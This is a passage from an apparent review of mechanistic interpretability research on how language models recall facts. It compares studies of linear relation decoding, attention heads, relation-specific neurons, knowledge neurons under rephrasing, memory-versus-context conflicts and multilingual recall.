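Changing the relation in a fact-recall prompt is roughly like changing the operation in an arithmetic prompt. Meng et al. and Geva et al. averaged their results over many relations. To find out whether a model recalls capitals, athletes' sports and people's mothers in the same way, researchers have to apply the same analysis to each relation separately.

### A linear map from subject to object

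Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, did this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J. Of these, 26 were factual. The others included grammatical relations, such as the past tense of a verb, and common-sense ones, such as the colour of a fruit. The researchers asked whether a single linear map could stand in for everything the model does between reading the subject and giving the answer:

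o ≈ β · W · s + b

Here s is the residual stream at the subject's last token, in an early or middle layer. The output o is the residual stream at the end of the prompt, after the last layer. Each relation has its own matrix W and vector b, which are the same for every subject.

The researchers derived this map from the model itself instead of training it on correct answers. They ran the model on a prompt about one subject and calculated how much each entry of o changes when each entry of s changes slightly, which gives W. They then chose b so that the map reproduces the model's o for that subject, and averaged W and b over eight subjects. For example, if s and o were single numbers and the model turned s = 2 into o = 7 with a slope of 3, then W would be 3 and b would be 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. For a subject with s = 4, the map would predict o = 13. In GPT-J, on the four relations for which they report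 this, the output changed 2.5 to 4.3 times as much between subjects as W predicted. They therefore multiplied W by a constant β, which was 2.25 for all relations.

They tested each map in two ways. The first was how often the map and the full model agreed on the first token of the answer for new subjects. They call this faithfulness, but it is not the faithfulness of a circuit, so "agreement" is a clearer name here. The second was to run the map backwards. GPT-J continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and gives "guitar" for Cat Stevens. If o and o′ are the two outputs, then

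Δs = W⁻¹ · (o′ − o)

is the change to the representation of Miles Davis that should make the model answer "guitar". The edit succeeds if it does. The table shows the results for eight of the relations.

| Relation | Different objects in the data | Agreement | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 98% | 94% |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 95% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 88% | 99% |
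| Sport a person plays | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company that makes a product | 30 | 31% | 54% |
| Mother of a person | 962 | 14% | 39% |
| CEO of a company | 287 | 6% | 31% |

Agreement was above 60% for almost half of the relations. The researchers tested only subjects for which GPT-J gave the right answer, so the low figures are not due to the model failing to recall the facts. None of the other linear methods they tried did better than 6% on CEOs.

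Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the map fails when a relation has too many possible objects, especially names of people or companies. That fits the results for mothers and CEOs, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the map does much better at predicting a verb's past tense (76 possible objects) than the company that makes a product (30). A past tense usually resembles its verb, while a product's name need not reveal its maker. It may therefore also matter whether the model can derive the answer or has to memorize it.

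These results describe the form of the computation, but not which parts of the model carry it out. GPT-J could use the same attention heads for capitals and mothers, with an extra non-linear step for mothers. It could also use entirely different heads for capitals and sports, even though a linear map works well for both.

Another experiment suggests that the subject's tokens carry the answer regardless of the rest of the prompt. The researchers tried to mislead GPT-J with false statements such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", either repeating them or telling the model to repeat them. When they repeated the statements, GPT-J's top answer was correct only 2% of the time, but applying the linear map to the subject's last mention, here "England", gave a correct top answer 54% of the time.

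### Prominent facts and obscure ones

Large differences between relations also appear in a much newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on it in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* and found 87.5% agreement for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. But they interpret the difference in another way. They think a linear map works when the subject's representation already makes the answer prominent, before the model has processed the question.

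To test this, they estimated a similar map from the neutral prompt "[subject] is known for", which doesn't specify a relation, and checked how highly this map ranked the model's answer for each relation. Across 28 relations, the ranking correlated with agreement at 0.74, and the association held in all seven models they tested. Much of the difference between relations may therefore come from what the model associates with a subject in general.

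Agreement for fathers, mothers and CEOs was 26 to 38 percentage points lower than the neutral map predicted, so something besides prominence makes these relations difficult. Capitals also fit the theory poorly, because their linear map works very well even though OLMo mentioned the capital in only 29% of cases when it wrote freely about countries, compared with 69% for an athlete's sport.

Agreement can also be misleadingly high. For 54 of 91 people, the model's answer to the question about their university began with "University". A map can match that token without identifying the university. Hernandez and colleagues had warned of this problem, which affects any study that scores only the first token.

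According to Rohweder and colleagues, Merullo and colleagues found in 2025 that linear maps work better when the subject and object often occur together in the training data. Valer and colleagues found in 2026 that how well the maps work also depends on the model, the layer and the phrasing. The percentages for GPT-J are therefore poor guides to relations in general. The 14% figure, for example, might be much higher for a set of famous mothers.

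### Adding up partial answers

The linear map treats everything after the subject as one step. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda examined the heads and MLP blocks that carry out this step in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", covering ten relations.

Because the residual stream is a sum and its conversion into logits is nearly linear, the researchers could calculate how much each part adds directly to the logit of each token. A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the tokens it attends to. They could therefore also separate what a head contributes from the subject's tokens from what it contributes from the words for the relation. They found four kinds of contribution at the last token:

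- Subject heads draw on the subject and promote its properties, such as Italy and Rome for the Colosseum. Their contribution from the subject's tokens is on average more than ten times that from the relation's.
- Relation heads show the opposite ratio. They promote many possible answers to the question, such as Italy, Spain and France, but don't favour the correct one.
- Mixed heads draw on both and usually favour the correct answer.
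- MLP blocks promote many answers of the right type, as relation heads do.

The following table shows how such contributions could add up to the right answer. All its figures are invented.

| Contribution to the logit of | Italy | Spain | Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Mixed heads | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MLP blocks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |

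The subject heads promote Italy and Rome alike, and the relation heads promote Italy and Spain alike. Italy scores highest because it is the only word that both sets of heads promote. Pythia's actual output is similar. On the Colosseum prompt, Italy ranked first, followed by Albania, another country, and then Rome.

Two further observations support this account. A subject head for sports still promotes "basketball" when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. When the researchers swapped the outputs of the five most important relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average. This is expected if those heads promote sports in general.

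### How the shares differ between relations

Over the whole dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP blocks 30%. To measure each group's importance, the researchers removed its direct contribution and recorded how much the model's loss rose. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, so a rise of 0.7 roughly halves that probability. *Summing Up the Facts* gives the rises as percentages, but the loss before removal differed between relations, so the table below shows absolute rises instead.

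| Relation | Prompts | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport a person plays | 15 | 0.11 | 1.73 | 2.35 | 3.29 |
| Country of a landmark | 7 | 1.28 | 3.62 | 1.91 | 1.06 |
| Capital of a country | 10 | 0.95 | 2.91 | 1.28 | 3.14 |
| Main nutrient of a food | 11 | 3.05 | 0.17 | 1.11 | 3.03 |

Removing the subject heads barely affected questions about sports but was the most damaging change for questions about nutrients. Removing the relation heads affected questions about nutrients less than those about any other relation. These differences are large, but with 7 to 15 prompts per relation, some may reflect the particular facts chosen. The researchers also acknowledge that the boundaries between the types are somewhat arbitrary.

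The researchers classified the heads separately for each relation, so the relation heads for sports may not be the same as those for capitals. The table therefore also doesn't show a single set of heads that the model uses in different proportions. Some heads do recur, including one in layer 13 that is important for both sports and countries, and a subject head in layer 17 that promotes a country's currency and cities as well as its name.

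The division into subject and relation heads was less clear in a larger model, Pythia-6.9B. One of its relation heads promoted "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham, although it attended only to the words "plays the sport of". Other heads had apparently copied information about the athlete to those words. When the researchers stopped those words from attending to the athlete's name, the relation head promoted the same sports for every player.

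The general idea of additive recall has held up better than this classification of heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) still describes recall as the sum of contributions from several mechanisms, and cites a 2025 study by Yu and colleagues as further evidence. The proportions found in Pythia-2.8B are more likely to be specific to that model, because Qwen models rely more on attention for recall than GPT-type models do.

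### Recognizing the relation

Popovič and Färber also compared 16 relations from FewRel, a collection of sentences in which annotators have marked the subject, object and relation. They tested four instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They removed names from ordinary sentences and asked the model to fill in the blanks, whereas most studies of recall use a template for each relation.

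They recorded what each attention head added to the residual stream just before the model wrote the object. They then trained a probe, a linear classifier, to identify from these outputs which of the 16 relations a sentence expressed, using only five examples of each relation. The table shows the probe's precision (the share of its predictions of a relation that were right) for Llama-3.1-8B. It also shows how many different objects each listed relation has in Wikidata, a public database of facts.

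| Relation | Different objects in Wikidata | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Constellation of a star | 88 | 98.8% |
| Position a player plays | 408 | 85.6% |
| Sport | 2,170 | 76.2% |
| Mother | 371,609 | 43.9% |
| Part of | 576,931 | 40.5% |
| Spouse | 826,642 | 40.1% |
| Follows (in a series) | 1,706,612 | 65.9% |

The probe is better at recognizing relations that have fewer possible objects. Across all 16 relations, the rank correlation between the number of objects and precision is about −0.89, calculated from the published figures. The order of the relations was similar in the other three models.

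For the relations that the probe recognized well, its evidence also came from fewer attention heads. Popovič and Färber measured this by ranking the heads by their contribution to the probe's decision and counting how many it took to reach 95% of the total. They point out that the concentration is a property of the trained probe and not of the model. A probe may rely on three heads even when thirty carry the same information, so the result doesn't show that a model recalls constellations with a few specialized heads and spouses with many.

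The low precision for family relations may also be due to overlap between the relations. The 16 relations include mother, child and spouse, and a sentence about one of them often mentions the others. In Wikidata, a person and their mother have two direct links on average, while a star and its constellation have one. A probe could therefore confuse mother with child even if the model fills in the right name easily. Popovič and Färber list overlapping relations as one possible explanation and say that their evidence is only correlational. They found little sign that the probe merely picked up characteristic words, since only 5% to 8% of its errors closely followed the vocabulary typical of the wrong relation.

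The probe identified the constellation relation almost perfectly, but Hernandez and colleagues' linear map reproduced only 41% of GPT-J's answers about constellations. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models and prompts, but it suggests that relations differ both in how clearly a model represents what is being asked and in how simply it gets from the subject to the answer.

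### Neurons that matter for one relation

A probe can't show whether the model uses the information that the probe detects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, tested this more directly. They switched off the neurons that scored highest for one relation and measured how well the model could still recall facts with that relation and with others. A neuron scores highly if the examples that activate it most are examples of the relation in question. Popovič and Färber adapted this selection method for attention heads.

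Certain neurons mattered for particular relations. Switching off more of them caused the model to lose more facts, so a relation did not seem to depend on one or two essential neurons. Some neurons were important for several relations, including relations that had little to do with each other. Switching off the neurons for one relation could improve recall for another, which suggests that the relations interfere with each other in the intact model.

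This is better evidence than the probe provides that the model uses different parts for different relations. However, if every prompt about mothers contained the word "mother", a neuron that responds to that word would pass the same test as one that responds to the relation. Liu and colleagues found that some of the neurons also mattered in other languages, so those probably do more than recognize an English word.

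### Relation first, entity later

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, found that in four models, information about the relation takes effect at the last token before information about the entity. The entity is whatever the question is about, such as a country, a verb or a chemical element. The prompts came from eight families: capitals, official languages, past tenses, present participles, plurals, opposites, comparatives and chemical symbols.

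The test, a form of activation transfer, copies the whole residual stream at the last token from a donor prompt into a target prompt, one layer at a time. For example, the target might be "The capital of France is". If the donor is "The official language of France is" and the model then answers "French", the copied activation has changed the relation. If the donor is "The capital of Japan is" and the model answers "Tokyo", it has changed the entity. Agarwal tested every second layer and defined the onset as the first tested layer where the transfer worked more than 40% of the time both there and at the next tested layer.

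| Model | Layers | Relation takes effect | Entity takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | layer 6 | layer 18 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | layer 10 | layer 20 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36 | layer 16 | layer 32 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | layer 14 | layer 24 |

The order stayed the same for cutoffs from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap is less certain. It shrank from 10–16 layers to 4–10 layers with a cutoff of 50%.

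In the first transfer, the model might have copied "French" from the donor, since that is also the donor's answer. Agarwal therefore used the official language of Japan as the donor and left the target as the capital of France. At the best middle layer, the model answered "French" or its equivalent in 79% to 86% of cases, and gave the donor's answer, such as "Japanese", in no more than 11%. The donor never mentions France, so the model must have applied the donor's relation to the target's country. Cheng and colleagues use the same reasoning in their transfers from problems with letters.

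Another experiment showed that information about the entity is present early, but at the entity's own token rather than the last one. Agarwal replaced the activation at "France" with the one at "Japan" from the donor prompt. In early and middle layers, this changed the answer to the donor's in 90% to 100% of cases, while the same swap at the last token did so in only about 2%. In late layers, the swap worked in 2% to 4% of cases at the entity and 88% to 97% at the last token. The delay therefore comes from moving the information to the last token, not from retrieving it late.

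These results agree with Geva and colleagues' finding that the relation reaches the last token before the subject does. They extend it to newer models and to prompts about grammar, and the test is stronger because the transferred activations produce specific new answers. But each of the eight families has only one wording, and the relation always comes before the entity, as in "The capital of [country] is". Word order is probably not the cause, because Geva and colleagues found the same order of events when the subject came first. However, nobody has checked this in Agarwal's four models with the same test. Agarwal also notes that ordinary questions, longer contexts and free-form reasoning remain untested.

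The range of relations is narrower than the eight families suggest. Agarwal can change the relation while keeping the entity only when there are two questions about the same entity. Three pairs of families allow this: capitals and official languages, the two verb forms, and the two questions about adjectives. Plurals and chemical symbols have no obvious partner, so they presumably contribute only to the results for entities. If so, capitals and official languages are the only relations about the world, rather than about words, for which the experiment measured when the relation takes effect. The onsets are also averages, which could hide a family with a different order.

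### Common stages and different parts

The evidence for a common mechanism across types of relation is strongest for the stages of recall. Models gather information about the subject at the subject's own tokens, and the last token receives information about the relation before it receives information about the subject. Causal experiments on several models support both claims. There is also reasonably good evidence that contributions from several parts of the model add up to the answer, but it comes from a small set of very simple facts.

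The components that carry out these stages differ more across relations than the stages do. Some heads and neurons serve several relations, while others matter mainly for one, and how much attention heads contribute relative to MLP blocks seems to change with the question. The mapping from subject to answer is nearly linear for capitals but far from linear for mothers and CEOs. A circuit for capitals is therefore a reasonable guide to where and when a model processes other facts, but a poor guide to which heads and neurons it uses.

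Family relations would be the best test of how general the stages are, because the linear map almost always fails on them and Agarwal did not include them. Researchers could copy activations between "The mother of [person] is" and "The father of [person] is", using people whose parents the model names correctly. If the relation still took effect in the middle layers and the person took effect only later, the order of the stages would not depend on how simply the model gets from the subject to the answer.

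## Fact recall under rephrasing and in other languages

If a model recalls a fact the same way regardless of wording, the parts that matter for "The capital of Ireland is" should also matter for "Ireland's capital is". The prompts share a subject and relation, so any difference between their circuits must come from the wording or from noise. The strongest version of this idea is that a few MLP neurons store each fact.

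### Neurons that several wordings have in common

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai, Dong and colleagues called these "knowledge neurons" and looked for them in BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. They scored the MLP neurons at the blank with integrated gradients, the technique EAP-IG is based on, raising each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value in 20 steps.

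The wordings came from ParaRel, a collection of templates written by experts. Dai and colleagues used 34 of its relations, with an average of 8.63 templates each. For every fact, they took the following steps:

1. Score the neurons separately for each wording.
2. For each wording, keep the neurons that score more than 20% of the highest score.
3. Keep only the neurons that remain for more than a certain share of the wordings.

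The share in the third step started at 70%. The researchers then adjusted it until the facts of a relation had between two and five neurons on average. They reasoned that a neuron that expresses the fact should matter for every wording, so this step should remove neurons that respond to a particular word or sentence structure.

This left 4.13 neurons per fact. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 neurons on average, and two facts with different relations shared 0.09. Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. When the researchers chose neurons by activation alone, setting them to zero lowered the probability by 1.5%.

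So some neurons influence the answer under several wordings. But this procedure can't show that the model stores a fact in a few neurons regardless of wording, because the third step removes the neurons that depend on the wording, and the researchers chose the cutoff to leave only a few. The share of each wording's neurons that this step removes would better indicate how much the wording matters.

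Dai and colleagues also tested the neurons on new wordings, using sentences from the web. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object, with the object blanked out, and close to zero on sentences that contained only the subject and on random text. The neurons for Dublin were most active on sentences that call it "the capital and largest city" of Ireland, and much less active on one that calls it an iconic destination. The neurons evidently respond to more than the two names, but they might respond to the word "capital" rather than to the fact.

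### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to the grammatical rule that "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" with plural ones. For each pairing of one of these words with a noun, they looked for neurons in BERT that mattered across 1,000 sentences containing the pair. The same neuron appeared for every pairing with "these" or "those". Another appeared for 93% of the pairings with "this" and 75% of those with "that".

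By Dai and colleagues' criteria, the model therefore has neurons for grammatical number that are about as localized as its neurons for facts. Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "several" less likely. It also had this effect on "scattered", which can describe singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

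A model could store grammar rules and facts in the same way, so finding similar neurons for grammar doesn't by itself count against knowledge neurons. The small effects are a more serious problem. Switching off the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues also cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023) in which edits to knowledge neurons produced the intended new fact between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. A 29% fall would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, for example, which would usually still leave it as the most likely answer.

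Niu and colleagues then looked at ROME, Meng and colleagues' method for editing a whole MLP block. ROME's edits had carried over to 96.4% of rephrased prompts, but those prompts kept the subject's name. In one example, Niu and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache. The edited model still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain" and "odontalgia", probably because ROME ties the new answer to the neuron activations at the subject's last token, and a different name produces different activations there. On larger sets of facts, at least 96% of the edits worked on the original prompt in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B. Scores were much lower when the researchers reworded the answer, for example by asking for someone's occupation instead of their field of work.

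Niu and colleagues also confirmed that the edits work in only one direction. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is weaker evidence about the effect of wording, because the reversed prompt has a different subject.

### Measuring agreement between rephrasings

Instead of discarding the neurons that change with the wording, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, counted them. They found a separate set of neurons for each ParaRel wording of a fact and calculated

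consistency = (neurons in at least two sets) / (neurons in any set)

Suppose the sets of neurons for three wordings are {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {B, F, G}. Two of the seven neurons, A and B, appear in more than one set, so the consistency is 2/7, or 0.29. This measure is generous, since it gives 0.29 even though no neuron appears in all three sets.

The researchers repeated this with three methods for finding the neurons and called a fact inconsistent if its score was below a fixed threshold. The table gives the range of average scores across the three methods.

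| Model | Average score of consistent facts | Average score of inconsistent facts | Facts that all three methods class as inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.21–0.25 | 0.03 | 42% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20–0.21 | 0.04 | 55% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.16–0.19 | 0.03 | 77% |

The scores are more informative than the percentages in the last column, which depend on the threshold. Even for the facts that count as consistent, at least three quarters of the neurons typically appear for only one wording. With Dai and colleagues' method, the average score over all facts is about 0.13 for GPT-2, 0.11 for Llama 2 7B and 0.05 for Llama 3 8B, calculated from the published figures.

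These scores are very low, but we don't know how low they would be without rewording. To find out, researchers could put an irrelevant sentence in front of an unchanged question and see how many neurons recur. The agreement between the three methods only partly protects against errors, since all three build on integrated gradients and may go wrong in the same way.

The model's answers also depend on the wording. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote 4,100 templates for 41 relations, partly with GPT-4, and also varied the subjects' names. For three versions of BERT, two prompts about the same fact led to the same answer only 15% to 17% of the time. If a model answers "Dublin" to one wording and "Cork" to another, we should expect different neurons to matter. A comparison of neurons should therefore use only wordings that lead to the same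 answer.

Chen and colleagues provide causal evidence. They found the neurons for one wording of a fact, set those neurons' weights to zero, and tested whether the model had lost the fact under that wording and others. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B, where a higher score means a more successful edit. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Facts and neurons erased | Original wording | Other wordings | Unrelated questions | Rise in perplexity |
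|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 4% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for one wording | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Inconsistent facts, neurons for all wordings | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 105% |

For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons for one wording hardly affected the others. Erasing the neurons for all wordings affected them all, but it also damaged the model badly. GPT-2 showed the same contrast, with scores on other wordings of 0.47 for consistent facts and 0.09 for inconsistent ones. The consistency measure therefore predicts whether an edit carries over to other wordings, which would be unlikely if the differences between the sets of neurons were only noise.

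From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons for inconsistent facts are specific to the question rather than the fact, and that attention selects which neurons the model uses for a given wording. When they reduced the attention paid to the most attended tokens, the neurons for that wording became less active, while the neurons for other wordings changed little. But the neurons for other wordings may not have been very active to begin with. Weaker attention to the subject would also lower the activity of any neuron that depends on the subject, so the experiment doesn't establish that attention selects between different sets of neurons that store the same fact.

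ROME's success on rephrased prompts may be compatible with these results, since ROME acts on the middle layers at the subject's last token, while Dai and colleagues' neurons are at the position of the answer and mostly in the top layers. Different wordings could easily rely on the same information at the subject but on different neurons near the output. The size of the change may also matter, since an edit to knowledge neurons changes only a few neurons rather than a whole block.

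### Correct answers for different reasons

Nearly all these studies assume that a model has recalled a fact if it gives the right answer. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) point out that a model could complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it knows about the author or because the name sounds Swedish. They inspected the 1,209 CounterFact prompts used in earlier work on GPT-2 XL. For 510 of them, the model could probably have used a cue such as how the name sounds, and for 365 the subject was so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorized the fact.

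They built new sets of prompts for GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, and used rephrasings to help sort them. A prediction counted as confident if the model ranked the same answer in its top three for at least five wordings.

- Exact recall: the answer is correct and confident, the subject is well known, and the researchers' filters find no obvious cue.
- Heuristics: the answer is confident, but the subject is an invented person, so the model can't have memorized anything about them.
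- Guesswork: the answer is of the right type, such as a city, but changes with the wording.
- Generic text: the prompt is the start of an ordinary sentence that doesn't call for a fact.

Saynova and colleagues then repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing and Geva and colleagues' attention blocking on each set. The table shows the results for GPT-2 XL. The last two columns give the largest fall in the probability of the model's answer, first when the last token can't attend to the subject and then when it can't attend to the remaining words.

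| Type of prompt | Where causal tracing finds the largest effects | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | MLP blocks in middle layers, subject's last token | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics | no decisive position | almost none | about 20% |
| Guesswork | late layers, last token of the prompt | 40% | 50% |
| Generic text | late layers, last token of the prompt | 7% | 50% |

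Only exact recall clearly shows the pattern that Meng and colleagues described. The average over an equal mix of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork also showed that pattern, although two thirds of the prompts did not. Likewise, Geva and colleagues' figures of 60% for the subject and 35% to 45% for the other words look like an average of exact recall and guesswork.

This supports the original account for facts that a model recalls, but it means the account applies to far fewer correct answers. It also makes wordings harder to compare. If a model recalls a birthplace under one wording and guesses it from the person's name under another, the circuits will differ even though the answer is the same, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model stores the fact twice.

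But the sets also differ in other ways. The heuristics prompts all have invented subjects, while the exact recall set for GPT-2 XL contains only 191 different facts in 1,322 prompts. The results also depended on whether the model assigned its answer a high or low probability, so some of the difference between recall and guesswork may be due to that probability.

These results don't show whether exact recall uses the same neurons for every wording. Chen and colleagues speculate that facts a model has learned well may be the consistent ones, and Saynova and colleagues' sets would be good for testing this. If the consistency score were much higher for exact recall than for guesswork, many of the inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B might be ones the model has only partly learned.

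Saynova and colleagues used only templates that begin with the subject, a limitation they say their study shares with earlier interpretability work. Geva and colleagues are a partial exception. They checked both word orders, but that check covered only the order in which information reaches the last token. A prompt that ends with the subject, such as "Name the capital of France", would be a harder test. The subject's last token would also be the prompt's last token, so the model would not have to gather information about France at one position and then move it to another. The model would also have processed the relation before the subject, so it could use the relation from the start to select what it retrieves about France.

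### When the prompt contradicts the model's memory

Wording also affects whether a model answers from memory. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked for the capital of Poland. The model can answer from memory (Warsaw) or from the prompt (London). They tested GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using one template and one relation.

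In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment with 31 models from the Pythia, GPT-2, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families. They used 47,299 prompts about capitals and added five relations: an athlete's sport, a book's author, a company's headquarters, a company's founder and a country's official language.

Two trends from the original study mostly held. Larger models gave the memorized answer more often on all six relations (rank correlations with size of 0.43 to 0.81). For some relations, this is partly because small models haven't memorized the facts. Even when the prompt contained no false statement, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly. Capitals and official languages are a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters have usually memorized the answers. The correlations were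 weaker there, at 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages.

Models also tend to rely more on memory for countries that people write about often. This trend was clear in 17 of the 31 models but disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that these two models may have seen even obscure countries often enough to remember their capitals well. But they estimated frequencies from a general collection of texts rather than the models' training data, so the estimates may simply be less accurate for Qwen3.

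Phrasing had a much larger effect. The researchers kept the false statement and changed only the text after it, testing five versions with 2,000 prompts about capitals each. Qwen3-14B preferred the memorized capital 0% of the time when asked a direct question, 95% when continuing "Of course, the capital of Poland is", and 71% when "Of course" was removed. Qwen3-32B went from 2.1% to 95.2%. The largest difference between two versions was 6.6 to 16.4 percentage points in the GPT-2 models, but it reached 89.8 points in Pythia-12B and 82.4 points in a Ministral model.

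These figures are striking, but the scoring exaggerates them because it compares only the probabilities of the two candidate answers and counts the higher one. If a new phrasing moved Warsaw from slightly less probable than London to slightly more probable, and did the same for every other country, the share of memorized answers would rise from 0% to 100%. The phrasings also differ in what they imply. After a false statement, "Of course" can suggest that the speaker is correcting it, so a person might change their answer too.

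The surrounding text also mattered. In Pythia-2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant biology between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29% to 93%. The same text lowered that share in several Qwen3 and Ministral models. When the statement was negated (for example, "the capital of Poland is not London"), Pythia-160M still preferred the named city in 97% of cases, compared with 9% for Pythia-12B. The smallest model was apparently repeating a city from the prompt regardless of the negation.

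These results are all behavioural. To look inside the models, Fouilhé and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the two answers' probabilities at each layer. In every model family, one answer became clearly more probable than the other only in the second half of the network. They tested this with and without the biology text and with and without "not", but did not compare the five phrasings layer by layer. So we don't know whether "Of course" makes the model use different parts or changes how much each of the same parts contributes.

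Yu, Merullo and Pavlick also identified attention heads that promote either the memorized answer or the one in the prompt. Fouilhé and colleagues did not retest those heads, but they cite Li, Chen and Tong (2025), who found that such heads can switch roles when the conflict between the two answers changes slightly. If so, a head that promotes the memorized answer on one template may promote the prompt's answer on another, and a label such as "memory head" would be valid only for the prompts used to assign it.

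### The stages of recall in other languages

Translating a question changes its wording but not the fact it asks for. Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, studied recall in English and ten other languages, including Spanish, Russian, Turkish, Korean and Arabic. Two of their models, XGLM and EuroLLM, continue text as the GPT models do. The third, mT5, has an encoder that processes the prompt and a separate decoder that generates the answer.

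They first repeated causal tracing. In EuroLLM and mT5, the MLP blocks at the subject's last token mattered, as they do in GPT-2 XL, and the pattern was very similar across languages. In XGLM, these blocks had no such effect, even in English. In the late layers of all three models, both MLP blocks and attention mattered, whereas Meng and colleagues had found that mainly attention mattered there. The causal tracing results therefore differed mostly between models, not between languages.

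The flow of information was also similar across languages. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject did the most damage in the later layers, as in English GPT models. But the other words mattered in both early and late layers, so these results don't show that information about the relation reaches the last token strictly before information about the subject.

The last stage depended more on the language. Fierro and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP block at the last token and checked whether the answer ranked first. In XGLM and EuroLLM, attention produced the answer in English, but MLP blocks often did so in the other languages, even when no earlier attention block had. In mT5, the decoder's attention to the encoder produced most of the answers. The test misses answers that a block ranks second, and success rates varied between languages.

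### Copying activations between languages

To find out when the model determines the language of its answer, Fierro and colleagues copied the last token's residual stream from an English prompt into another prompt at the same layer. The table gives an example of each of the three prompt combinations they used, along with the answer that indicates which information has reached the last token.

| Copied from | Copied into | Answer | What the copied activation supplies |
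|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is | The language spoken in Germany is | Berlin | the relation, but not yet the answer Paris |
| France's capital is | La capital de Alemania es ("The capital of Germany is") | Berlin, in English | the output language, but not yet the answer Paris |
| France's capital is | El idioma oficial de Francia es ("The official language of France is") | París, in Spanish | the relation, but not yet English as the output language |

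All three models frequently gave the answers in the first two rows, and XGLM and EuroLLM also frequently gave the one in the third. In the third row, the English prompt probably supplied the relation, which the model then applied to the Spanish word for France. Since both prompts are about France, this result alone could also mean that the model copied the idea of Paris from the English prompt and expressed it in Spanish. But in that case, the prompts in the second row should often have led to "París" too, and they rarely did.

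In XGLM and EuroLLM, the last token thus receives the relation first and the output language later, shortly before the model produces the answer. In some languages, copying middle-layer activations from an English prompt with the same relation made the correct answer more probable, perhaps because the model may process the question better in English. In mT5, the relation and the language arrived at about the same layers, and the answer in the third row was rare. Fierro and colleagues think this is because mT5's decoder can read the finished encoding of the prompt at every layer and so doesn't need to collect the information in stages.

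The order may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues (2024), cited by Fierro and colleagues, studied translation and concluded that models settle the output language first. In a translation prompt, however, the output language is part of the request, much as the relation is part of a question about a capital. The two results are compatible if models first identify the task and only then apply it to the particular word or subject.

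This is good evidence that the model can combine a representation of the subject in one language with a relation it has processed in another. Similar causal tracing results across languages are weaker evidence, because they could also arise if each language had its own copy of the mechanism in the same layers. But copying the whole residual stream can't show which heads or neurons the languages share, so these results are consistent with the low neuron overlaps that De Varda and colleagues found for arithmetic in Spanish and Italian words. The source prompt was also always in English, so the results don't show whether a relation from a Turkish or Korean prompt would work equally well in an English one.

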